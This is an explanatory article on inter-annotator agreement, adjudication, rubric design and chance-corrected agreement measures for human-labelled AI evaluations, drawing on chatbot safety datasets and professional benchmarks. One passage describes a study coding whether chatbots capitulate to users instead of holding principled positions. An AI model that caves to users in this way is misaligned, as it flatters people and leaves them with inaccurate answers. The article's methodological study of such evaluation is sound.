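# Inter-annotator agreement and adjudication when human judgments define an evaluation standard

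## How human judgments become an evaluation standard

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same things independently give the same answers. Adjudication is a further human decision that settles their disagreements. Both matter most when human judgments are the only answer key for a test of an AI system. For example, people have to judge whether a chatbot's reply to a worried user is acceptable, and they often disagree.

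A typical benchmark allows only one answer per item, even when annotators disagree. DICES-350 is a set of 350 conversations in which people were told to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 annotators in the United States judge whether the chatbot's last reply in each conversation was safe. In one of these replies, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) later reexamined the labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They found that college-educated annotators had mostly marked the tea reply unsafe, while annotators with a high-school education or less had mostly marked it safe.

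The split over the cough was not unusual. After dropping 19 annotators for careless work, Aroyo and colleagues had 36,400 judgments, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Trust-and-safety experts had also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter, saying unsafe where the crowd said safe on 30% of the conversations and the reverse on only 4%. So a safety filter that always matched the crowd's majority would score 100% against the crowd's labels and about 66% against the experts'. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compare the same two groups in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* and point out that the conclusion can change depending on who judges safety and who defines it.

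### From a quality to a score

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that teams should treat labelling as measurement, which involves defining a concept, building an instrument for it, applying the instrument to each case, and checking whether the results are sound. An AI evaluation translates the quality of interest into a rubric (the written criteria and scale), then into independent labels, a gold label for each item, and finally a score, and information can be lost at each step.

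The DICES rubric divides "safety" into sixteen questions under five headings: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. Under these questions, a reply that engages with a political controversy can count as unsafe, though probably not every user would call it that. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) first asked clinicians what a chatbot should and should not do in 72 scenarios involving teenagers, then turned their answers into 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review. Those criteria also cover failures to act, so a bland reply that overlooks a hint of suicide fails under them but might well pass under DICES, even though both teams say they measure safety. Such gaps are hard to repair later because careful labelling cannot make up for a consideration missing from the rubric.

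Someone also has to divide the material into items, each of which is one thing to judge. A researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had searched trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Because lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, the research team could not tell whether to code a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team chose to code longer stretches of text, which it expected to raise agreement. However, a remark made three times then counted only once, even though, as the researcher observed, repetition adds to the effect on listeners.

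Annotators, the people who judge the items, should work independently. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, gives a good example. Two experts each read the instruction, the interaction history, the screenshot and the safety protocol. Neither could see which model had produced the output, its automated score or the other expert's judgment. The team computed agreement from those labels before a third expert adjudicated. Agreement computed after adjudication would mean little, because the adjudicator would already have resolved the disagreements.

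A label usually doesn't record the reason behind it. In DICES, an annotator's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of the sixteen questions, so two people count as agreeing even if one objected to misinformation and the other to bias. Some labels may not be human judgments at all. Two of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to keep crowdworkers from using a language model for the task.

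The several labels for each item then have to be reduced to one. Aggregation does this by a rule, most often a majority vote. Adjudication uses a further human decision, made by a third person or through discussion. Harvey and colleagues use "adjudication" for every way of arriving at the final label, but the narrower sense is worth keeping because nobody looks at the item again in a majority vote. The final label is called the gold label, and the evaluation treats it as correct. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the normal route to a "gold standard", but disputes that every item has one correct label.

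A "gold" label is treated as the correct answer but may be wrong, since annotators are needed only when nobody already has the true answers. The label also doesn't record how close the decision was, so a vote of 53 to 51 and a unanimous vote of 104 can produce the same label. Several of the interviewed researchers believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still produced single labels because the next stage of their work required them.

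The scoring method depends on what is being tested. For a safety filter or an automated judge, the score is typically the share of items on which the verdict matches the gold label. A chatbot produces new replies, so a person or a model has to judge them against the rubric. Mock and colleagues used a language model to judge replies in 32,555 simulated conversations. A system prompt that told the chatbots they were talking to a teenager and instructed them to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The overall rate does not show that failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52% in the conversations where the subject came up.

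### Agreement without correctness

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments agree. Validity is how well those judgments measure the quality they are meant to measure. Teams find reliability much easier to check than validity and can be tempted to use it as a substitute.

Annotators can agree perfectly and all be wrong. In a hypothetical example, three annotators are asked to judge the chatbot's last reply in ten conversations where the user says something vile and the chatbot declines to join in. All three misread the instructions, judge the whole conversation, and mark all ten unsafe. A fourth annotator who followed the instructions would look unreliable, and a manager who filtered out dissenters would remove the only correct labels. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES annotators made this mistake, systematically marking conversations unsafe when the user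 had behaved badly and the chatbot had not.

In that example the annotators were wrong despite correct instructions, but bad instructions can produce the same result. If a rubric required annotators to mark any mention of drugs as unsafe, they would agree almost completely, but they would also mark a pharmacist's leaflet as unsafe. In *Counting on Consensus*, an overview of agreement measures, James (2026) writes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can yield high agreement, and that tight deadlines may also inflate it by pushing people towards superficial judgments.

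Reliability is still necessary. If an annotator's answers change at random from one day to the next, they cannot be measuring the intended quality. Yet few teams check whether the same person gives the same answer twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing so, and one of their interviewees doubted that anyone ever had. Teams mostly check validity informally. Nearly all the interviewees looked through a sample of labels to see whether they seemed right, but teams rarely report doing this.

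### Where disagreement comes from

Disagreement does not prove that the labels are bad. It can come from slips, unclear instructions, missing information, ambiguous items, differences of expert judgment or differences of value, and the right response depends on the cause. Published lists classify these causes differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews one list with four causes: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The researchers who compiled it found that subjectivity was the dominant cause of disagreement in labels for offensive language.

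The simplest source of disagreement is annotator error. Annotators get tired, go by keywords instead of reading, or click through carelessly. The 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped included some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Errors can cause a large share of disagreements. For example, *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), which examined labels for names in text, attributed 41.5% of the disagreements in one set to annotator error. But that figure depends on the guidelines. When the supermarket chain Edeka is somebody's destination, annotators may label it a place or an organisation. According to the study, this disagreement is an error under one set of guidelines, but would count as the result of a change in definitions under another.

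Annotators can also disagree because the instructions are unclear. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". An annotator may label Berlin a location or an organisation, and both are reasonable unless the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments. In DICES, some annotators marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, but the experts labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the safety policy, which did not make clear whether changing the subject was good enough, and they think the stricter annotators had a point.

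Sometimes the instructions are clear but the item lacks a fact the annotators need, so retraining them would not help. For example, a slur may be hate speech or a group's own reclaimed word, depending on who wrote it, and annotators may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Harvey and colleagues call this problem "impossibility" and recommend reprocessing the data or removing the item.

An item can be ambiguous even when annotators have all its context. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's answers, reprints a conversation from a larger DICES set in which the user says that all is well and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The reply could be tactful or sulky. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) attributes such cases to the item and the guidelines together, and describes them as corner cases in which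 even an expert would not know what to do. Adding a rule to the guidelines can get annotators to label these replies the same way, but they then agree because they follow the same convention, and the replies are still ambiguous.

Experts also differ, even when they have the same facts. James notes that variability persists among specialists in medical imaging. Two clinicians might read the same message from a teenager and disagree on whether a chatbot should press for details immediately or keep the conversation going first, because each is estimating a risk that nobody can observe directly. Discussing shared cases may bring their estimates closer, but some uncertainty about the teenager will remain.

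Differences of value concern what counts as harm, or how much of it is tolerable. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) report in *DiaSafety-CC* that raters from different cultures can give the same dialogues different safety labels. In a DICES conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded with kind words about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to find this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. The disagreement between education groups over the tea for the cough may not be a difference of value, because the method that Oesterling and colleagues used can show which annotators disagree about what, but not why. The gap might come from different estimates of the medical risk, or from different experience, as easily as from different values.

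More care would remove most slips and most unclear instructions, and it would supply missing information wherever that information exists. It would reduce, but not eliminate, disagreement over ambiguous items and among experts. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a remedy for subjectivity, and annotators who follow a precise rule will agree. But when the disagreement is about values, whoever writes the rule has settled the dispute for the annotators. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Nobody can make that precise without choosing whose understanding of those words prevails.

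Misdiagnosing the cause of low agreement can also harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues recount a study of annotation managers who treated every low-agreement label as an error. The managers rejected many annotators' work and declined to pay them, although problems with the instructions or the items were the more likely cause of disagreement on that scale.

### A standard for measuring and a target for training

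Developers often use the same human labels both to evaluate a system and to train it. In evaluation, the labels stay separate from the system, and developers compare its behaviour with them. In training, developers adjust the model until its outputs resemble the ones that annotators approved. Oesterling and colleagues note that safety annotations serve as training data, as reward signals during training and as the basis of evaluations.

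A bad label does different damage in a test than in training. Suppose the ten polite refusals that three annotators marked unsafe go into a test. A chatbot that refuses properly would be marked wrong on those ten items, but the chatbot itself would not change, and anyone who reread the conversations could correct its score. In training, enough labels of that kind would push a model away from refusing in hostile conversations, including ones no annotator saw, and correcting the labels would not change the model until someone retrained it. If the test labels came from the same annotators, developers would not see the problem in the test results either, because a model that had learned the annotators' mistake would get credit for repeating it.

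## Writing the rubric that annotators apply

A team writing a rubric has to decide whether annotators should apply someone else's rule or give their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. A team needs a prescriptive rubric to test whether a chatbot follows a company's safety policy, because the annotators' opinions of the policy don't matter, and a descriptive one to test whether users find the chatbot's replies acceptable.

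Under a prescriptive rubric, disagreement is a problem to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear or incomplete. Under a descriptive rubric, disagreement may reflect the differences in opinion that researchers want to study, but it can also come from an annotator's mistake, and there is no correct label to help them tell which. Röttger and colleagues therefore argue that agreement on descriptive labels shows at best how subjective the task is, not how good the data are. Descriptive labels are also expensive, because a representative picture of a population's views takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per item. One toxicity dataset they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 texts.

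To compare the approaches, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators in the descriptive group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. The table gives raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure that is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely.

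| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed no more than the descriptive group did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Telling annotators to apply a standard apparently did little until the team wrote the standard out. If a rubric has a prescriptive question but only a one-line definition, annotators will probably give personal opinions, which readers of the results may mistake for applications of a rule.

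### Yes/no criteria, scales and pairs

The rubric also sets the form of the annotators' answers. Yes/no criteria are the simplest, but they don't record how fully a reply meets them. If the criterion is "advises the user to see a doctor", a reply that mentions doctors in passing gets the same "yes" as one that explains when to go and why.

A rating scale records degree, but annotators then need to agree on where each level ends. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a small study of a language model's corrections, two people applied a five-level rubric. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.68 when the researchers collapsed the levels into two, and lower on the full scale. Agreement was higher with two levels because collapsing removed the boundaries they had disagreed about, not because either person judged better. Collapsing levels this way is harmless only if the evaluation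 doesn't need those distinctions.

Annotators can also rank every reply in the same order but use the numbers differently, so that one person's 3 is another's 4. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that choosing the better of two replies avoids this problem but does not scale to large datasets. Forty replies make 780 possible pairs. A choice between two replies also doesn't show whether either is good enough, so a chatbot could win every comparison even if all its replies were unsafe. Pairwise comparison suits questions about which system is better, as in GDPval, where experts compare pieces of professional work, but not questions about whether a system meets a requirement.

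### One overall judgment or several separate ones

Annotators using a holistic rubric weigh the considerations in their heads and give one overall judgment. With an itemised rubric, which education researchers call analytic, they judge each consideration separately, which makes disagreements easier to trace.

Itemised rubrics seem to improve agreement modestly. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 studies in which rubrics improved reliability if they were itemised, topic-specific, and accompanied by examples or training. It also cites a later study of high-school English and mathematics teachers, which found only a slight advantage for itemised grading.

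Itemising can also change what the rubric measures. Huynh and colleagues used student essays that had both holistic and itemised scores. The itemised rubric included conventions, which raters using the holistic rubric were told to ignore, and left out awareness of the audience, which the holistic rubric mentioned. Even a perfect grader's item scores would therefore not add up to the holistic score.

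A rubric also needs a rule for combining the item scores. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every item and higher on at least one. This rule avoids choosing weights, but an essay with much better ideas and slightly worse spelling counts as neither better nor worse. They found that such conservative rules tended to lower agreement between model judges and people.

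### Drafting, piloting and freezing

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2026) is a set of open-ended questions in law and finance whose rules for writing criteria are a useful checklist. Its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria came from 182 professionals. Each criterion had to be correct, cover exactly one thing, contain everything the grader needed to know, and have a yes/no answer on which most readers would agree. Together, the criteria for a task had to cover everything in a perfect response without penalising the same mistake twice.

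These rules are hard to follow in practice. One published criterion, for a question about a bank's cash reserves, requires the response to state all four steps that the bank should take after an early warning. A response that names three of the steps gets none of the 10 points, the same as a response that names no steps. Four separate criteria, one for each step, would have distinguished the two responses.

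Negatively worded criteria can also cause errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion that a reply passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. Two of the five model judges passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions, although one of them had correctly explained that it should fail. People may well make the same mistake when "yes" means that something is missing. PRBench avoids this by wording criteria to describe what is present in the response, and giving negative weights to those that describe something that shouldn't be there.

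Anchor examples are items that the team has already labelled to show annotators what each answer means. Huynh and colleagues chose three for each essay question, one high, one middling and one low on every sub-criterion, and excluded them from the analysis. Otherwise, annotators would have been grading items whose answers they had already seen. Consistently good or bad examples don't help much with mixed cases, so a rubric also needs a few examples close to the boundary, with the reason for each decision.

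The next step is a blind pilot, in which people who did not write the rubric apply it to a small set of items, independently and without knowing which system produced each one. The rubric's writers are poor test subjects because they already know what they meant. A pilot can also reveal gaps outside the rubric. In the pilot for Messer and colleagues' grading study, two experienced programmers asked for more information about the assignment, so the researchers gave every later grader the specification, the template code and an outline of what the students had learned.

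*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes a rubric revised after a pilot. Annotators outside the research team judged, among other things, whether a chatbot's change of position had a principled basis or was mere capitulation. In a pilot on 30 conversations held out from the main set, agreement on this question fell below the team's threshold of 0.7. The team tightened the rubric and recoded the conversations, and kappa reached 0.74 for one model and 0.72 for another. It had fixed the threshold and the new rules before seeing any full results. Without a threshold set in advance, a team can keep rewriting the rubric until it likes the agreement score. If it has already seen the results, it may also unintentionally favour wording that improves them.

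The team should record which version of the rubric the annotator used for each label. If a rule changes halfway through, the earlier and later labels reflect different criteria, and the team has to relabel the affected items or analyse the two sets separately. Han and Kim froze all six of their rubric versions before the evaluation and listed every change to their plan with its date and reason. Changes to anchor examples should be tracked in the same way as changes to the text, since replacing one borderline example can change how annotators apply a rule even if its wording stays the same.

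### A good answer in five criteria

Suppose a user has had a cough for three weeks and asks a chatbot what to do. A team splits "a good answer" into five weighted yes/no criteria. The annotators agree completely about two replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the user to see a doctor | 9 | Yes | No |
| Names a warning sign, such as coughing up blood | 7 | Yes | No |
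| Suggests a way to ease the cough at home | 4 | No | Yes |
| Asks whether the user smokes | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains any medical term that it uses | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Share of criteria met** | | 40% | 60% |
| **Weighted score** | | 64% | 36% |

If two annotators independently have a 0.9 probability of agreeing on each of five criteria, they would give identical answers on about 59% of replies (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). To reach 90%, they would have to agree on each criterion about 98% of the time. The median legal task in PRBench has 17 criteria, and at 0.9 each, two annotators would match on the full set only 17% of the time.

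Disagreements on different criteria may not be independent, since a confusing reply is likely to cause several at once, which concentrates them in fewer replies. If annotators agree on each of the five criteria for 90% of replies, they could agree on all five for anywhere from 50% to 90% of replies. The figure is 90% if all the disagreements fall on the same replies, and 50% if no reply has more than one. If a team reports only the average across criteria, readers can't tell where in this range its annotators were.

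Some disagreements also matter more than others. The weighted score here follows PRBench's method, which adds the weights of the criteria that a reply meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. A disagreement over whether a reply recommends a doctor moves the score by 36 percentage points, but one over medical terms moves it by 8. The weights also affect the ranking, since Reply A wins under the weights in the table but Reply B would win if every criterion counted equally. To make weights more consistent, Akyürek and colleagues had experts first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then pick a number within that level's range.

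Suppose Reply A also tells the user to take leftover antibiotics. None of the five criteria covers this, so Reply A still scores 64% and the annotators still agree on every criterion. If the team adds a criterion for recommending leftover antibiotics, with a weight of −10, Reply A falls to 24%, below Reply B, which stays at 36%. No agreement statistic computed on the original five criteria could have revealed the omission.

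The score also depends on whether a criterion penalizes a mistake or rewards avoiding it. If the team instead awarded 10 points for *not* recommending leftover antibiotics, the same two replies would score 46% and 54%. Akyürek and colleagues' alternative score measures where a response's total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals, so it gives 46% and 54% under either wording.

### What the experts agreed on

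PRBench's experts based their questions on their own work or on what clients asked them, and wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an automated check tested for breaches of the drafting rules. Independent experts then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and accepted 93.9% of the criteria.

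The 93.9% figure is about the criteria, and nobody graded a response to produce it. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement on grading separately, by having two experts judge responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure for two annotators, was 0.589. The two figures are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Quoting 93.9% as the reliability of PRBench's grades would still be wrong, because experts can accept a criterion as reasonable and disagree about whether a response meets it.

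*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026) contains over 7,000 human judgments, each on whether one response met one criterion. Its 80 tasks cover physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The same expert wrote the task and its 15 to 60 criteria, justified each criterion, then judged responses from three models. This took 10 to 20 hours per task, and Wang and colleagues banned language models throughout. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of their high standards, but it also means an expert's wording often failed to satisfy another expert in the same field.

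To validate ProfBench's judgments, two more annotators with matching expertise judged 1,127 of the response-criterion pairs again, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912. The comparable figure for PRBench is 0.589, not 93.9%, because both kappas measure agreement on whether responses met the criteria. The projects used different tasks, responses and annotators, so the difference cannot be attributed to the wording alone. Some of ProfBench's criteria do look easy to check. One requires the response to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments, which an annotator can check by looking for that statement.

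Neither project's figures show whether another expert, given the same task, would have written similar criteria. PRBench's reviewers came closest to testing this, but they judged criteria that were already written, and a reviewer could accept all of those while thinking an important one was missing. A stronger check would have a second expert write a rubric from scratch, then compare how the two rubrics rank the same responses.

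### One rubric, 28 graders

PRBench and ProfBench relied on selected experts and several rounds of review. Messer and colleagues studied a more ordinary arrangement, in which people receive a rubric and start grading. They paid 28 students at King's College London, all proficient in Java, to grade first-year programming projects with a rubric the course had used for years. Twenty-one of the students had never graded before. In each group of four, everyone graded the same 40 projects, giving letter grades for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

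The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Krippendorff considers any alpha below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions. Alpha averaged 0.22 for correctness and below 0.1 for each of the other qualities. Gwet's AC2, which treats chance differently, gave averages between 0.59 and 0.64 for the same grades, still below 0.667. The two measures can diverge widely when most grades fall in one part of the scale, and most of these projects got high grades.

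Vague wording in the rubric probably contributed to the graders' disagreement. A project earned a D for correctness if "some" tasks were incomplete and a C if it worked on the "majority" of inputs. Graders were most consistent at the bottom of the scale, where a program might not run at all, and least consistent between C− and B+. One project received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. Its program opened three windows, one of which had no visible function. Two graders marked it down heavily for this, while the other two focused on the optional features the students had added. A rule for weighing bugs against extra features might have brought those grades closer together.

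Individual graders were also inconsistent. Messer and colleagues repeated one project from the first batch in the second, and 22 of the graders didn't notice. Only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades both times. Across all the graders, the grade for correctness changed by an average of 1.8 steps, where one step is the distance from A to A−. Yet 24 of the 28 said in interviews that they had graded consistently.

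One repeated project per person is weak evidence about any individual. The study also had no comparison group with a different rubric or with training, so it cannot separate the effect of vague wording from that of inexperience. It does show that giving everyone the same rubric does not guarantee agreement. Better wording also has limits, since differences between criteria explain little of the disagreement among physicians on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

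### Buying agreement by leaving things out

One objection to tight rubrics is that they produce agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to judge. This would happen if the course replaced "code elegance" with "no single-letter variable names". Messer and colleagues expect that a more explicit rubric would also require a less open assignment, leaving students less room for creativity.

The pilot in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* shows a subtler version of the problem. One new rule required annotators to choose "capitulation" whenever the basis for the chatbot's change was ambiguous, so two equally unsure annotators would now count as agreeing. Another allowed "principled" only if the annotator could quote supporting words from the chatbot's message. The paper acknowledges that the new rubric is more conservative about "principled" by construction, and its appendix preserves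 the original coding, so readers can check how much the new rules changed the results.

Testing the objection means changing the rubric while keeping the items the same. Röttger and colleagues did this with human annotators. Their guidelines clearly raised agreement, but the study did not test whether the labels were better. Most of the recent experiments use model judges, which limits what they can show about human annotators.

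Han and Kim ran the most direct of these tests. They split the rubrics for three existing datasets into 75 sub-criteria, found the ones on which five model judges disagreed most, and had one of those judges, Claude Opus 5.5, clarify the wording. As a control, they had it edit an equal number of other sub-criteria in the same way. On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, clarifying the contested sub-criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, while the control edits made almost no difference. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

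Their explanation also applies to people. An unclear clause has several possible readings, and an editor who sees only that the judges disagree can't tell which reading the experts intended, so the editor may rewrite the clause in a way that gets the judges to agree on the wrong one. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to locate unclear clauses, then using the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what the clauses should mean.

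Other experiments confirm that a rubric's wording can raise or lower validity. Huynh and colleagues gave model judges extra context and three examples for each essay question, then compared their scores with existing human ones. On one question, these additions brought GPT-4o closer to the human ranking on all five sub-criteria but moved a Llama model further away on three of them. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better response in 100 pairs, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics generated by a model. Their accuracy fell to 61% with the generated rubrics, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two annotators are very few, but the result suggests that a poor rubric can lead competent people to the wrong answer.

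None of these experiments had people grade the same items with and without the hard criteria, so they test the objection only indirectly. They do refute the assumption that higher agreement means a better rubric. A team can guard against the problem by keeping a hard criterion and reporting its agreement separately, instead of deleting it to raise the average. It can also have a separate group of experts judge some items as a whole, without seeing the criteria. If the experts reject replies that score well on the rubric, their reasons will show what the rubric omits or weights wrongly.

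## Measuring agreement

PRBench's 0.589 and ProfBench's 0.912 are chance-corrected, so their meaning depends on how chance agreement is modeled. All such figures start from raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. If two people mark 100 chatbot replies safe or unsafe and match on 80, raw agreement is 80%. With more than two annotators, researchers compute it over pairs of annotators. Three annotators form three pairs, so a 2–1 vote gives one matching pair out of three. If 53 people call a reply safe and 51 call it unsafe, raw agreement on that reply is 49.5%.

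Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare across tasks. Two annotators choosing at random between two equally likely labels would match on half the items on average, and with three such labels they would match on a third. Chance agreement is higher when some labels are used more often than others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of conversations in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of the utterances (0.95² + 0.05²), so a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

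Most chance-corrected coefficients have the same form:

(A − E) / (1 − E)

Chance-corrected agreement is (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the annotators exceeded chance, and the denominator is how far they could have exceeded it. The result is negative when annotators match less often than chance predicts. E comes from a model of how people would label if they weren't really agreeing, not from observation, and different models give different coefficients for the same labels, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*.

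### Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa

In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so A is 0.70. One annotator labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40.

| Coefficient | How annotators would label by chance | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Every label is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.400 |
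| Scott's pi | Both use each label at their average rate | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each uses each label at his or her own rate | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.348 |

A team could raise S by adding labels that nobody uses, because S sets E, the agreement expected by chance, to 1 divided by the number of labels. Pi and kappa avoid this flaw by estimating E from the labels that annotators gave.

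Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any fixed number of annotators per item. An item's agreement is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. If *n* people label an item and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*, this share is the sum of *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) over all labels, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). A is the average of this share over all items. E is the sum of *p*ⱼ² over all labels, where *p*ⱼ is the share of all annotations that are *j*.

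Fleiss' kappa is an extension of Scott's pi, because Fleiss pooled everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio trace much of the confusion between kappa and pi to this name. Carletta's 1996 paper *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* persuaded computational linguists to adopt "the kappa statistic" from content analysis, but it recommended Fleiss' version of pi. In a report, "kappa" alone may therefore refer to either Cohen's kappa or Fleiss' version of pi.

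The choice between pi and kappa matters when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose one person marks 70 of 100 replies unsafe and the other marks only 30, all among those 70. They agree on 60 replies, which gives a kappa of 0.31 and a pi of 0.20. Kappa is higher because Cohen's model treats the difference in strictness as fixed, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Pi can never exceed kappa, and the two are equal only when both annotators use the labels at the same rates.

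Artstein and Poesio describe a long dispute over whether to use Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi. Some researchers, following the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, consider kappa unsuitable for measuring reliability. Others recommend reporting both, because they found cases where the two fall on opposite sides of a common threshold. Pi seems the better choice for a gold standard, because the team usually wants labels that don't depend on who assigned them, and the labels do depend on that when one annotator is much stricter than another.

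### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff wrote his coefficient in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. For nominal labels (categories without an order), the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't.

With two annotators and nominal labels, alpha is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction. Scott's expected agreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pooled labels, with replacement, match. Krippendorff's alpha uses the probability without replacement, so that no label is compared with itself. This multiplies the expected disagreement by *M*/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the total number of labels, and so α = π + (1 − π)/*M*. If pi is not negative, alpha exceeds it by at most 0.005 for 100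 items with two labels each (*M* = 200), and by at most 0.05 for ten items.

Some papers wrongly equate alpha with Cohen's kappa. James calls the two mathematically equivalent for two annotators, nominal labels and no missing data. *Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation* (Passonneau, 1997) argues for the equivalence by replacing each disagreement in alpha with 1 minus the agreement. The algebra works only if both coefficients use the same expected agreement, which they don't. Both came to 0.50 in Passonneau's worked example because the two annotators used the first label at similar rates, 61% and 57%, which made the difference too small to notice. For the annotators who marked 70 and 30 replies unsafe, alpha is 0.20 and kappa is 0.31.

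Alpha also works when some labels are missing. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item, whereas alpha can use any item with at least two. This suits crowdsourced work, where annotators join and leave partway through. Items with only one label are excluded because there is no second label to compare.

### Ordered levels and numerical scores

On a scale of poor, fair and good, a disagreement between fair and good is less serious than one between poor and good. Cohen's ordinary kappa counts them equally. Weighted kappa gives each pair of levels a penalty:

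weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of *w* × *o*) / (sum of *w* × *e*)

The sums run over every pair of levels the two annotators could assign to an item. For each pair, *o* is the share of items that received it, *e* is the share expected by chance given how often each annotator used each level, and *w* is the penalty. Linear weights set *w* to the distance between the levels. Quadratic weights set it to the distance squared, which penalizes a two-level disagreement four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

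Suppose two annotators rate the same 100 replies. Each rates 35 poor, 30 fair and 35 good, and they disagree on 20. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 however far apart the differing ratings are. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.86 if every disagreement is one level apart and 0.43 if every one is between poor and good. The weights express how serious the team considers each kind of disagreement, so the team should choose them before seeing the labels. Alpha handles ordered levels similarly, replacing the simple 0-or-1 distance with one that suits the scale.

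For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. ICC(2,1) divides the variation between items by the sum of that variation, systematic differences between annotators, and leftover error. ICC(3,1) omits the systematic differences. If one annotator gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, ICC(3,1) is 1, ICC(2,1) is 0.77, and raw agreement is zero. ICC(3,1) is the wrong choice if a reply has to score at least 3 to pass, because these annotators would disagree about the second reply. A third version, ICC(1,1), is for studies in which different people score different items.

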